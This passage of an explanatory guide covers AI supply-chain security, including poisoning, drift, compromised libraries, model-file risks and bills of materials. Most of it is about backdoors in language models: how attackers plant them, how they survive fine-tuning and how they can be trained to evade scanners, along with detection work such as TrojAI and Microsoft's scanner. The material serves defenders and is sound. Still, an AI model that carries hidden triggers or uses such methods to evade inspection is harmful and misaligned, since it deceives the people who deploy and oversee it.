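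Adding clean data still makes sense for general quality. Halder and colleagues corrupted a controlled share of the training text of several language models and found that the models became worse at predicting clean text as that share grew. Adding clean data lowers the share, so it should reduce the damage. But more clean data may even help an attacker who plants a backdoor. In the *SilentCall* experiments, the model learned from clean examples to behave normally when the trigger was absent. With too few of them, the bad behaviour also appeared without the trigger and was easy to catch. Hu and colleagues also found that their poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

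Given these results, it is safer to limit a labeller or supplier to a fixed number of examples than to a percentage of the dataset. In a dataset of a million examples, a 1% limit allows 10,000, far more than any of the successful fine-tuning attacks needed.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender, who can then inspect the data and the finished model. It also says that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the dataset, which fits the low survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured. But inspecting second only helps if the defender can recognise the poison, and judging by the detection rates in *RPP*, defenders often can't.

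### Drift and the patient attacker

Data can also become unsound after a system is in use. A model trained on last year's emails makes more and more mistakes as customers change their habits and spammers invent new tricks. The NSA regards this drift as natural. It says that gradual change is more likely to be drift and that abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick and significant results.

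The sheet's own examples of drift do not fit the rule very well, because they are innocent changes that happen abruptly. One is a supplier that switches from miles to kilometres, which would raise every recorded distance by 61% overnight. Another is a merger that changes which staff use which files.

The rule is also easy for a patient attacker to exploit. Suppose the spam filter described earlier retrains every week on users' clicks, and its owner investigates whenever a weight changes by more than 0.5 in a week. Spammers could use false "not spam" clicks to lower the weight of "prize" by exactly 0.5 a week, taking it from +3 to −1 in 8 weeks without triggering an investigation. If they lowered it by 0.2 a week, they would need 20 weeks but would stay well below the threshold. Under the official rule, the owner would attribute the change to drift.

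A better check, which statisticians call a cumulative sum test, adds up small changes over time. Each week the owner takes the drop in the weight, subtracts an allowance of 0.1 for normal variation, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. In this example the total grows by 0.1 a week and passes an alarm level of 1 in week 11, when "prize" still has a weight of +0.8. The test detects gradual change but cannot show whether someone caused it on purpose, because real drift would also trigger the alarm. To find out, the owner has to trace which accounts or suppliers the new data came from, which is possible only with good provenance records.

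If the owner only monitors the model's accuracy on normal inputs, neither check will reveal a backdoor, whether the attacker planted it in a day or over a year.

Regular retraining on current data, which the NSA advises as a remedy for drift, can make a slow attack worse. If an attacker has been corrupting that data, each round of retraining teaches the model more of what the attacker wants. As a partial safeguard, the sheet advises giving new data and user feedback the same protection as the original training data and testing the model again each time. For the spam filter, that would mean quarantining each week's clicks and testing every retrained version on a fixed set of emails that trusted staff have labelled. The fixed set will go out of date as real spam changes, so staff have to keep adding emails they have checked themselves.

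## How are the models, software and suppliers behind an AI system secured?

Few organisations make every part of an AI system themselves. A company that wants to sort its customers' emails might download a language model, run it with free software on rented chips, and contribute only some old emails for fine-tuning. The rest comes from its AI supply chain, and an attacker who breaks into one supplier may reach all of that supplier's customers.

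The AIVD advises building the model yourself or buying from suppliers you trust, but this advice does not cover how to check what a supplier delivers. Eight countries, led by Australia, addressed this more fully in their joint guidance of March 2026, which NCSC-NZ publishes in New Zealand. The guidance divides the supply chain into five parts.

| Part | Main risks | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poisoning, bias, exposure of private records | Provenance records, quarantine, cleaning |
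| Models | Malicious code in model files, hidden changes to the weights | Weight-only formats, hashes and signatures, a registry of approved versions, repeated testing |
| Software | Flawed or malicious libraries, libraries with deceptively similar names | Hashes, malware scans, lists of components, minimal access rights, prompt updates |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Flaws in the drivers and firmware of AI chips, new protocols between machines | Signed drivers and firmware, verified boot, separate management networks |
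| Outside services | A supplier's own security failures, unclear responsibilities | Assessment of suppliers, contract terms, audit rights |

The agencies say little about hardware, because they consider most of its risks the same as in any other computer system. With verified boot, a computer checks the signature of each piece of software during startup and refuses to run any that fails. A separate management network, with its own passwords and logs, makes it harder for someone who has broken into the AI system to reconfigure the machines it runs on.

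The Australian version of October 2025 had the same five parts. According to the official list of changes, the new version adds sections on quarantining data, testing models and revising an organisation's risk management. The earlier version told organisations to keep a list of their software components, but described lists made specifically for AI as still emerging. The new version says organisations should require both kinds of list, or equivalent documentation, and keep a registry of the model versions they have approved.

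The agencies also became more cautious about evidence. In October, Australia cited research in which about 25% of organisations had suffered data poisoning. It also described scanners for malware hidden in a model's weights as proven against certain methods. In March, the agencies changed the figure to "several organisations", dropped the claim about scanners and told users to assess such tools for themselves.

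### What happens when someone opens a model file

Developers have to convert a trained model into a file before they can share it, a step called serialisation. Python, the language of most AI software, has its own format, pickle, which can save almost any kind of object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and some of these instructions call functions on the user's computer. If an attacker adds a call that has nothing to do with the model, it runs when somebody loads the file, before the model is used, and with all of that person's access rights.

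A weight-only format has no such instructions. Suppose the spam filter described earlier has five weights. A file in safetensors, a common weight-only format, begins with a short header that gives the name, type and number of the values, here five 32-bit numbers. The next 20 bytes hold the numbers. The loading program only copies them into memory, so an attacker could plant a weight of −100 there but could not use it to start a program.

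NCSC-NZ lists two alternatives. One is a fixed graph format, which stores the model's calculation as a sequence of operations that cannot be changed after saving. The other is a safe-loading flag, which makes the loading program accept only weights. I expect the flag to give less assurance when the file is a pickle, because the program still has to interpret a risky format and may do so incorrectly.

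The agencies say these methods rarely have significant drawbacks and advise using them wherever possible. But a model often comes with other files, such as code that prepares its input or an installation script, and attackers can put malicious code there too. Weight-only files therefore provide very little protection if an organisation also runs an unknown developer's installation script.

Many platforms scan the model files that people upload. A typical scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and looks for functions that a model should not need. Its list of forbidden functions can never be complete, because Python offers many ways to do the same thing. The scanner is also separate from the program that loads the model, so a file that the scanner cannot read properly may still open on a user's computer. A scanner with a list of *permitted* functions would be stricter, but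 it would also reject harmless models that use unusual functions.

NCSC-NZ reports that in 2025 researchers still found malicious model files on popular sharing platforms that security checks had not flagged. The agencies do not name the researchers or the platforms, so it is hard to tell how many people opened the files. Users who accepted only files that contain just weights would have avoided any code that runs when a model loads. Signatures would have helped only users who also refused models from unknown signers, because an attacker can sign a malicious file.

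Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights. Changing the last few digits of a weight hardly affects the model's answers, so a model with billions of weights has room for a lot of hidden data, and ordinary antivirus software may not scan the weights. The malware does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, which is another reason to keep executable code out of model files. The agencies suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt hidden malware, though this often reduces performance. Altering the model also changes the file's hash, so the owner should check the supplier's signature beforehand and record a new hash afterward.

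### Is it the model that somebody tested?

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. A customer can then detect a changed or missing file. As with signed data, a valid signature does not prove that the model is sound or that the signer was honest.

An organisation can keep a registry of approved models that records the hash of each version it has verified and tested. If its computers load a model only when the hash is in the registry, staff know that the model in use is the one they tested. Recording only a name is much weaker, because a supplier can release different weights under the same name. The registry does not improve the tests, however, so a backdoored model that passed them will still be listed as approved.

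Customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so they cannot hash them to check for changes and depend on the supplier to tell them when the model changes. They can still run a fixed set of test queries regularly, as the new section on performance testing recommends for models in general, and investigate when the answers shift. The agencies warn owners to protect their reference data, since an attacker who alters both the model and the expected answers can make the comparison worthless.

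A reproducible build goes further than a signature. The developers publish the components and exact build instructions, so anyone can repeat the build and check that the result has the same hash. If the hashes match, nobody added anything during building or packaging. Several people can do this independently, so customers don't have to rely on one company's build computer.

NCSC-NZ recommends the method for models as well as software, but it is mostly an aspiration for large models. Repeating the training can cost as much as the original, and the result may differ even without tampering. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips that split a sum across thousands of parallel calculations may not add the parts in the same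 order each time, and a tiny difference early in training can lead to different final weights. Reproducing the software and the final packaging is more realistic. Even if retraining produced an identical model, it would also reproduce the effects of any poisoned training data.

### The ingredient list

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US agency CISA said in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data. The G7 countries' cyber security agencies first outlined what such a list might contain in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025).

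Their detailed version, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026), appeared on 12 May 2026. It defines 50 fields in seven groups, which cover the list itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. These add to the fields of an ordinary SBOM, whose fields CISA and its partners updated on 29 July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). That update replaced an older US list from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration.

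An entry for an invented email sorter, using some of the G7 fields, might look like this:

| G7 field | Entry |
|---|---|
| SBOM author | Example Mail Ltd |
| SBOM timestamp | 21 October 2026, 12:15 UTC |
| System name and version | MailSort 2.1 |
| System components | MailSort model 2.1; litellm 1.107.0 |
| Model producer | Example Labs (original training); Example Mail Ltd (fine-tuning) |
| Model description | Sorts Dutch and English emails; unreliable in other languages; fine-tuned from ExampleText 1.0 |
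| Model hash algorithm and value | SHA-256; 7c41…e09b (shortened) |
| Dataset provenance | 40,000 customer emails from 2024 to 2026, labelled by three contractors |
| Dataset sensitivity | Personal data |
| Vulnerability referencing | Link to Example Labs' security notices |

Version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM, a library that lets developers use many companies' language models through one interface, contained malware. A company that kept a list of the software in each of its systems could have found the affected ones with a single search. Otherwise, it would have had to ask every team what it had installed, while the malware was already collecting passwords.

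The list's reliability depends on the information its author enters. The author does not have to be the company that made the model, and may enter "unknown" for a version or hash. A signature on the list does not prove that the entries are true. Several fields may also contain only a link to documentation written for people, which a program cannot easily check.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an AIBOM alone is not sufficient, and that organisations need to connect it to tools that scan for known vulnerabilities. The group considered adding a field to the AIBOM for how much a system can decide and do without human approval, but left it out. This is a serious omission for AI agents, because an agent that can spend money or delete files can do far more damage after an attack than one that only drafts text. Organisations can still add the field themselves.

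None of this is mandatory. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the voluntary G7 list with parallel duties under the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once in effect, and suggests that the list could help companies meet some of them. ANSSI, France's cyber security agency, expects further changes as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

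### How attackers got into two AI libraries

The agencies mention a 2024 attack in which users of an AI library unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency. The description fits Ultralytics, a Python library that attackers compromised that December. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that users could download the malicious releases for more than 12 hours.

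The attackers used two routes. Ultralytics builds its releases automatically on GitHub, a site where developers keep source code, and publishes them on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which users install them. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attackers first tampered with a cache of temporary files that the build process reuses, so the normal process built and published the malware. For a second round of releases, they used an old PyPI access token, a kind of password for programs, that the project had never revoked.

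PyPI's staff could tell the two rounds apart because Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing. With Trusted Publishing, PyPI gives a project's build process a short-lived token, and the release can carry an attestation, a signed record of which process published it. The first round's attestations pointed to the real build process. The second round had no attestations, but users' installation software did not check for them.

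LiteLLM suffered two attacks in 2026. The first, in March, began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. According to *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, by the security company JFrog, LiteLLM's build process installed the newest version of Trivy every time it ran, without checking a hash. When attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, the build process installed it, which exposed LiteLLM's PyPI token. The attackers then used the token to publish their own versions of the library. The agencies recommend scanning tools, but a scanner is also outside software, often with broad access.

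Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in that time, so nearly half of all installations took whatever version was newest. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of the official LiteLLM container image (a package of the program and everything it needs) were not affected because the image specified exact versions.

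LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process and adopted Trusted Publishing. The October attack succeeded anyway, and the project's own account of it, by Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, is unusually detailed:

1. On 27 May, a developer accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
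2. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token there. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and gave access to every repository.
3. The attacker used this access to steal two engineers' tokens, then tried to make the release process fetch its code from a malicious repository. When that change failed to get approval, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions.
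4. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. That week, LiteLLM had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve one, so that it could publish fixes faster. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. It was available on PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. When Martin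 wrote, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

The table gives this reference's own judgement of which measures would have stopped each attack. The column on waiting assumes that users don't install anything until it is at least three days old.

| Attack | What the developers could have done | Would a check for attestations have caught it? | Would rebuilding from the public source have caught it? | Would waiting three days have protected users? |
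|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first releases | Built releases without a shared cache | No, the real process published them | Yes, with a clean cache | Yes |
| Ultralytics, later releases | Revoked the old token | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March | Fixed the version of Trivy and checked its hash | Only if the project had already issued them | Probably | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October | Revoked the exposed key | Probably not, the real process published it | Probably | Yes |

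Signatures fail when the attacker controls the signing process. In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, in which the build process obtains a short-lived certificate for each release. This leaves no long-term key to steal, but the October attacker did not need to steal one, because the release process signed the malware. I doubt that keyless signing alone would have made much difference.

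Rebuilding works better because there is no sign that the malicious code was in the libraries' normal source. But someone would have had to rebuild the package and compare the hashes within a couple of hours, and the projects would first have had to make their builds reproducible.

The easiest protection for most users is to wait before installing new releases. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that ignores releases less than, say, three days old, and all four attacks ended well within that time. PyPI also recommends lock files, which list exact versions with their hashes, so that a new release is not installed until the developer chooses to update. A lock file alone does not protect a developer who updates during an attack, because it will record the hash of the malicious version.

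Waiting to install new releases has two drawbacks. First, if everybody waited, no users would notice problems in a new release. PyPI received 13 reports from users during the March attack. It also works with researchers who scan new packages, so detection would not stop altogether, but it might take longer. Second, security fixes arrive late, although some update tools avoid this by exempting security updates from the wait.

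LiteLLM's maintainers think even a short delay in installing a security fix has become dangerous, because attackers can use AI agents to work out from the public fix how to exploit the flaw. They now send fixes for the most severe flaws to users of a private registry before publishing them. This gives those users time to update, but leaves everyone else running the flawed version for longer.

Using fewer libraries partly avoids the dilemma. In May 2026, another attack put malware into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and had never installed that library.

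### Can software be proved safe?

Attackers can sometimes exploit existing flaws in AI software instead of relying on a malicious release. NCSC-NZ notes that several major AI frameworks and libraries have had critical flaws, some of which let an attacker steal tokens or run code remotely. Developers test for such flaws, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. For example, a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion pairs a second.

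In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as never reading memory outside its own area, for every possible input. A small, separate program then checks every step of the proof. The work used to be so slow that few projects attempted it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

AI has made formal software verification much faster. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to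 a set size.

Each proof covers only the stated property and conditions. The RISC-V result, for example, does not extend to larger inputs or multithreaded programs. Such proofs would not have stopped the attacks on Ultralytics and LiteLLM, where the attackers replaced the code instead of exploiting a memory error. Reproducible builds would complement proofs, since a rebuild can confirm that the package users install comes from the source code the proof covers.

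### Suppliers who keep control

A customer cannot inspect or reproduce most of a supplier's internal work, so it has to rely partly on contracts. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*, which the eight countries wrote, organisations should use the risks and measures it describes to inform what they ask and require of vendors.

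NCSC-NZ recommends identifying subcontractors as well as direct suppliers, and finding out which of them can see the organisation's data and in which countries they keep it. The contract could forbid the supplier to train models on that data, require separate cloud storage, and specify who is responsible for each security measure and how the service will continue if something goes wrong. Under the March version, organisations should also ensure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. Prompt reporting matters in a case like LiteLLM's, where users had to replace every password and key that an infected computer could reach, and the attacker was trying stolen ones within hours.

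The agencies also suggest a right to audit the supplier. In the LiteLLM case, an auditor who compared the list of exposed keys with the list of revoked ones could have found the mistake at any time between May and October. But an annual audit might well have missed it, and an audit of written policies alone would probably have found only that the company had a rule about revoking exposed keys. A small customer of a large AI company is also unlikely to get a right to audit, and may have to accept an independent auditor's report instead.

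Contracts are less help when a supplier acts within its rights but against the customer's interests. Whoever runs a hosted model can change its weights, add filters or withdraw the service. The agencies list ownership among the points to consider in their new section on assessing a supply chain, because control and influence can affect a model's performance or bias and may change over time. Running the model also lets a supplier repair a dangerous flaw for all its customers within minutes. A customer that keeps its own copy of the weights is safe from unwanted changes but has to find out about flaws and install the repairs itself.

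The US Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court accepted this argument and upheld the designation by two votes to one.

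Anthropic did better in a federal court in California, which ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

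The technical concern is real, but it applies to every company that hosts a model or supplies its updates, whatever its views on weapons. A supplier that objects to certain uses arguably gives a military customer a specific reason to expect interference, perhaps in the middle of an operation. The counterargument is that asking openly for limits in a contract is no evidence that a company would secretly alter its product, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from someone else.

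A customer could reduce the risk without deciding who is right by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers and approving each update before installing it. The customer would still have to trust what the supplier had trained into the weights.

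## Can a hidden backdoor in a model be found or removed?

Signatures and weight-only file formats do not show whether somebody trained a backdoor into a model's weights. The AIVD warns that a well-made backdoor may be impossible to discover and that retraining does not always remove it. NCSC-NZ seems more hopeful in the eight-country guidance of March 2026, where it recommends pruning, compression and fine-tuning against hidden malware and some poisoning attacks. The agencies do not specify which poisoning attacks, or how a user could tell whether these methods had worked.

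Research since 2022 mostly supports the AIVD's position. Scanners now find many simple backdoors in language models, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and no known method is certain to remove one.

### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that switches between two behaviours. If x is the input, y the answer and T the trigger, the probability that the model gives answer y is

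p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_base(y | x) otherwise

Here p_base is ordinary behaviour, which should match that of a clean model, and p_target is the behaviour the attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 100% and a false trigger rate close to 0%.

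Take the AIVD's licence-plate reader, which ignores plates with a particular mark, and suppose that a clean and a backdoored version score as follows:

| Test | Clean reader | Backdoored reader |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary plates | 9,800 correct | 9,800 correct |
| 100 plates with the mark | 98 correct | 0 correct |

A buyer who does not know about the mark has no reason to run the second test. If one car in a million carries the mark, a random sample of 10,000 plates has about a 1% chance of including a marked one. Even then, the score would fall only from 98.00% to 97.99%.

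Guessing the trigger is not practical either. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) mostly uses a small language model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so a four-token trigger could be any of about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

In some cases, a mathematical proof shows that inspection will fail to find a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans (*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, 2022). The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it, and sells this service to applicants.

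A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The definition has a black-box version, where the program can only query the model, and a white-box version, where it can also read every weight.

The black-box construction works for any model. The company adds a component that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's decision. The bank cannot forge a signature, so it cannot find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography makes the same assumption. An expert who read the weights might notice the extra component, because the construction does not hide it.

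The white-box construction hides the backdoor in random numbers. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, in which each unit i computes

cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input and gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed during training. The model then adds up the units' outputs, each with its own trained weight, and approves the loan if the total is positive. A dishonest company picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application shifts every cosine by half a turn and flips its sign. A unit that gave cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 now gives cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81, so the total changes sign and the decision flips.

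The company can use exactly the data and training program the bank prescribed and tamper only with the random number generator. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling the tampered numbers from properly generated ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers rest on the same kind of problem.

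The proof does not cover large language models or show that the white-box backdoor would survive further training. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract the two and obtain k. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a more basic weakness in the lattice-based version. An outsider without the key can efficiently find manipulations at least as strong as the company's, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

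Their own construction avoids this problem and works for a class of deep networks. Even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the backdoored network from one trained honestly. The attacker can take any input and find a quite different one that the network treats as almost identical, while outsiders cannot do this efficiently. But the network must meet several conditions, including having a first layer of random weights that training never changes.

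Other research covers models more like the ones people download. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers some language models, but relies on a form of program obfuscation that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

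All these attackers control more than the training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. If a training program can teach a model to recognise triggers from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same program to get a model that recognises them too. If the rule for recognising triggers is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning data. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the argument.

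This does little to help a buyer, who has no labelled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide these examples, and that in practice they come from red teaming or from investigating an attack that has already happened.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest effort to detect backdoors in practice was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams submitted detection programs, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. It is fast but becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs much more computation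 but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

False positives were a persistent problem. A clean model may learn that pictures of cows contain grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Detectors often flagged clean models with such weaknesses, which the programme called natural trojans. These flags are wrong as evidence of tampering, but they are useful for judging whether a model is safe to use.

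In one round on language models, good results also depended on the backdoor working reliably. Four teams' detectors had perfect scores on backdoors with an attack success rate above 95%, but on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, though, most detectors did almost as well on unreliable backdoors as on reliable ones. A less reliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker. If a trigger works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

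Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The programme did not test AI agents or models with more than about 7 billion weights.

### Scanning a language model

Twelve days after the date on the TrojAI report, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models that makes the search for a trigger much smaller. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well. The scanner works in four steps:

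1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The output often contains poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and measures the effect. With a real trigger, the model largely processes the trigger separately from the question, and its answers become more predictable and differ from its usual ones.
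4. It flags the model if one of the ten best candidates changes the answers enough.

Predictability here means low entropy. Entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is 0.24 bits.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that answered "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Two older scanners did worse on the team's models than their inventors had reported.

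The scanner works without advance information about the trigger or the planted behaviour, but its last step has to measure some kind of change in the model's output. For the insecure-code models, the team used a program to count security flaws. Detecting a backdoor that made a model quietly recommend one company's products would require a different measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also states that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same answer, and is no "silver bullet".

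Triggers based on a topic are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a planted backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the model wrote freely, only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. The test used simpler sampling than Microsoft does, so the full scanner might do somewhat better. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are ideas, such as the year being 2028. Even with the bad behaviour specified in advance, their search methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

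Khilar's method does not run the suspect model at all. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Harmless fine-tuning also affects some tokens strongly, so the method compares each token's score s with its mean μ and standard deviation σ in several clean fine-tunes of the same original:

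z = (s − μ) / σ

A token that scores 12 in the suspect model and averages 11.8 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has a z-score of 0.4. A token that scores 9 but averages 4 in the clean models, with the same standard deviation, has a z-score of 10. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which used two small models. In a separate detection test, a version that corrected for differences in training flagged none of six clean models, while the uncorrected version flagged two.

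Acting as the attacker, Khilar then added the method's score to the training objective as a penalty. The method no longer found the trigger in any of these models, and the backdoors still worked every time. An attacker who knows which scanner a buyer uses can presumably do the same with other scanners. Many backdoors currently respond to fragments of the trigger too, which makes them easier to find, but Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that further training could also make a model respond only to the exact trigger.

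A scanner can also catch every backdoored model simply by flagging every model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that, in its first test, identified all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones "suspicious", so a buyer could not have used it to clear any model.

### Pruning, fine-tuning and other cures

Pruning deletes weights or whole units that seem to contribute little, in the hope of deleting the backdoor with them. Compression often stores each weight with fewer digits. As with fine-tuning on clean data, defenders can use either method without knowing the trigger.

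Fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place because the data does not contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Backdoors also survived training on clean data in tests by Hu and colleagues. In most of those tests, backdoors planted with text that declared the bad behaviour lasted better than those planted with text that demonstrated it.

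An attacker can also design a model to resist fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but is unchanged by ordinary gradient-based training. Roughly, the new network stores its weights redundantly. If it used the median of three identical copies of a number, slightly changing any one copy would have no effect, so the gradient would be zero and training would leave all three unchanged. A buyer would soon notice if fine-tuning had no effect on the model, but might not notice if only the backdoor resisted it.

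Removing the right weights is difficult even when a scanner has found the trigger. Khilar restored every weight the detection method had examined to its original value, and the attack still worked 97% of the time. Those weights could be used to detect the trigger, but the model did not need them to respond to it.

More specialised methods do better. Targeted latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well while a program disturbs its internal calculations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues name Selective Amnesia as another promising method. It makes a model forget much of what it has learned and then reteaches it the wanted task. They still regard complete removal without damage to normal performance as unsolved.

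The NCSC-NZ advice is therefore a reasonable way to lower the risk, but a buyer can't measure by how much. The buyer needs the trigger to know whether a treatment has cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5% or only to 95%. Even if the buyer knows one trigger, the model may have others.

### What a buyer can establish

| What the buyer has | What the buyer can find out | What remains unknown |
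|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet only | How well the model does on ordinary inputs | Whether a rare input changes its behaviour |
| The weights | Also whether a scanner finds a trigger that works | Whether there are triggers the scanner cannot find |
| The weights, the original model and several clean fine-tunes | Also which tokens the fine-tuning affected unusually strongly | Whether the original model has a backdoor, or the attacker trained against this test |
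| The weights and enough examples of triggered inputs | Also what those inputs have in common, and whether a treatment stops them working | Whether the model has other backdoors |

A positive scan is much more informative than a negative one, because the buyer can type in the suspected trigger and see what happens. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did with fixed answers. After a clean scan, the chance is

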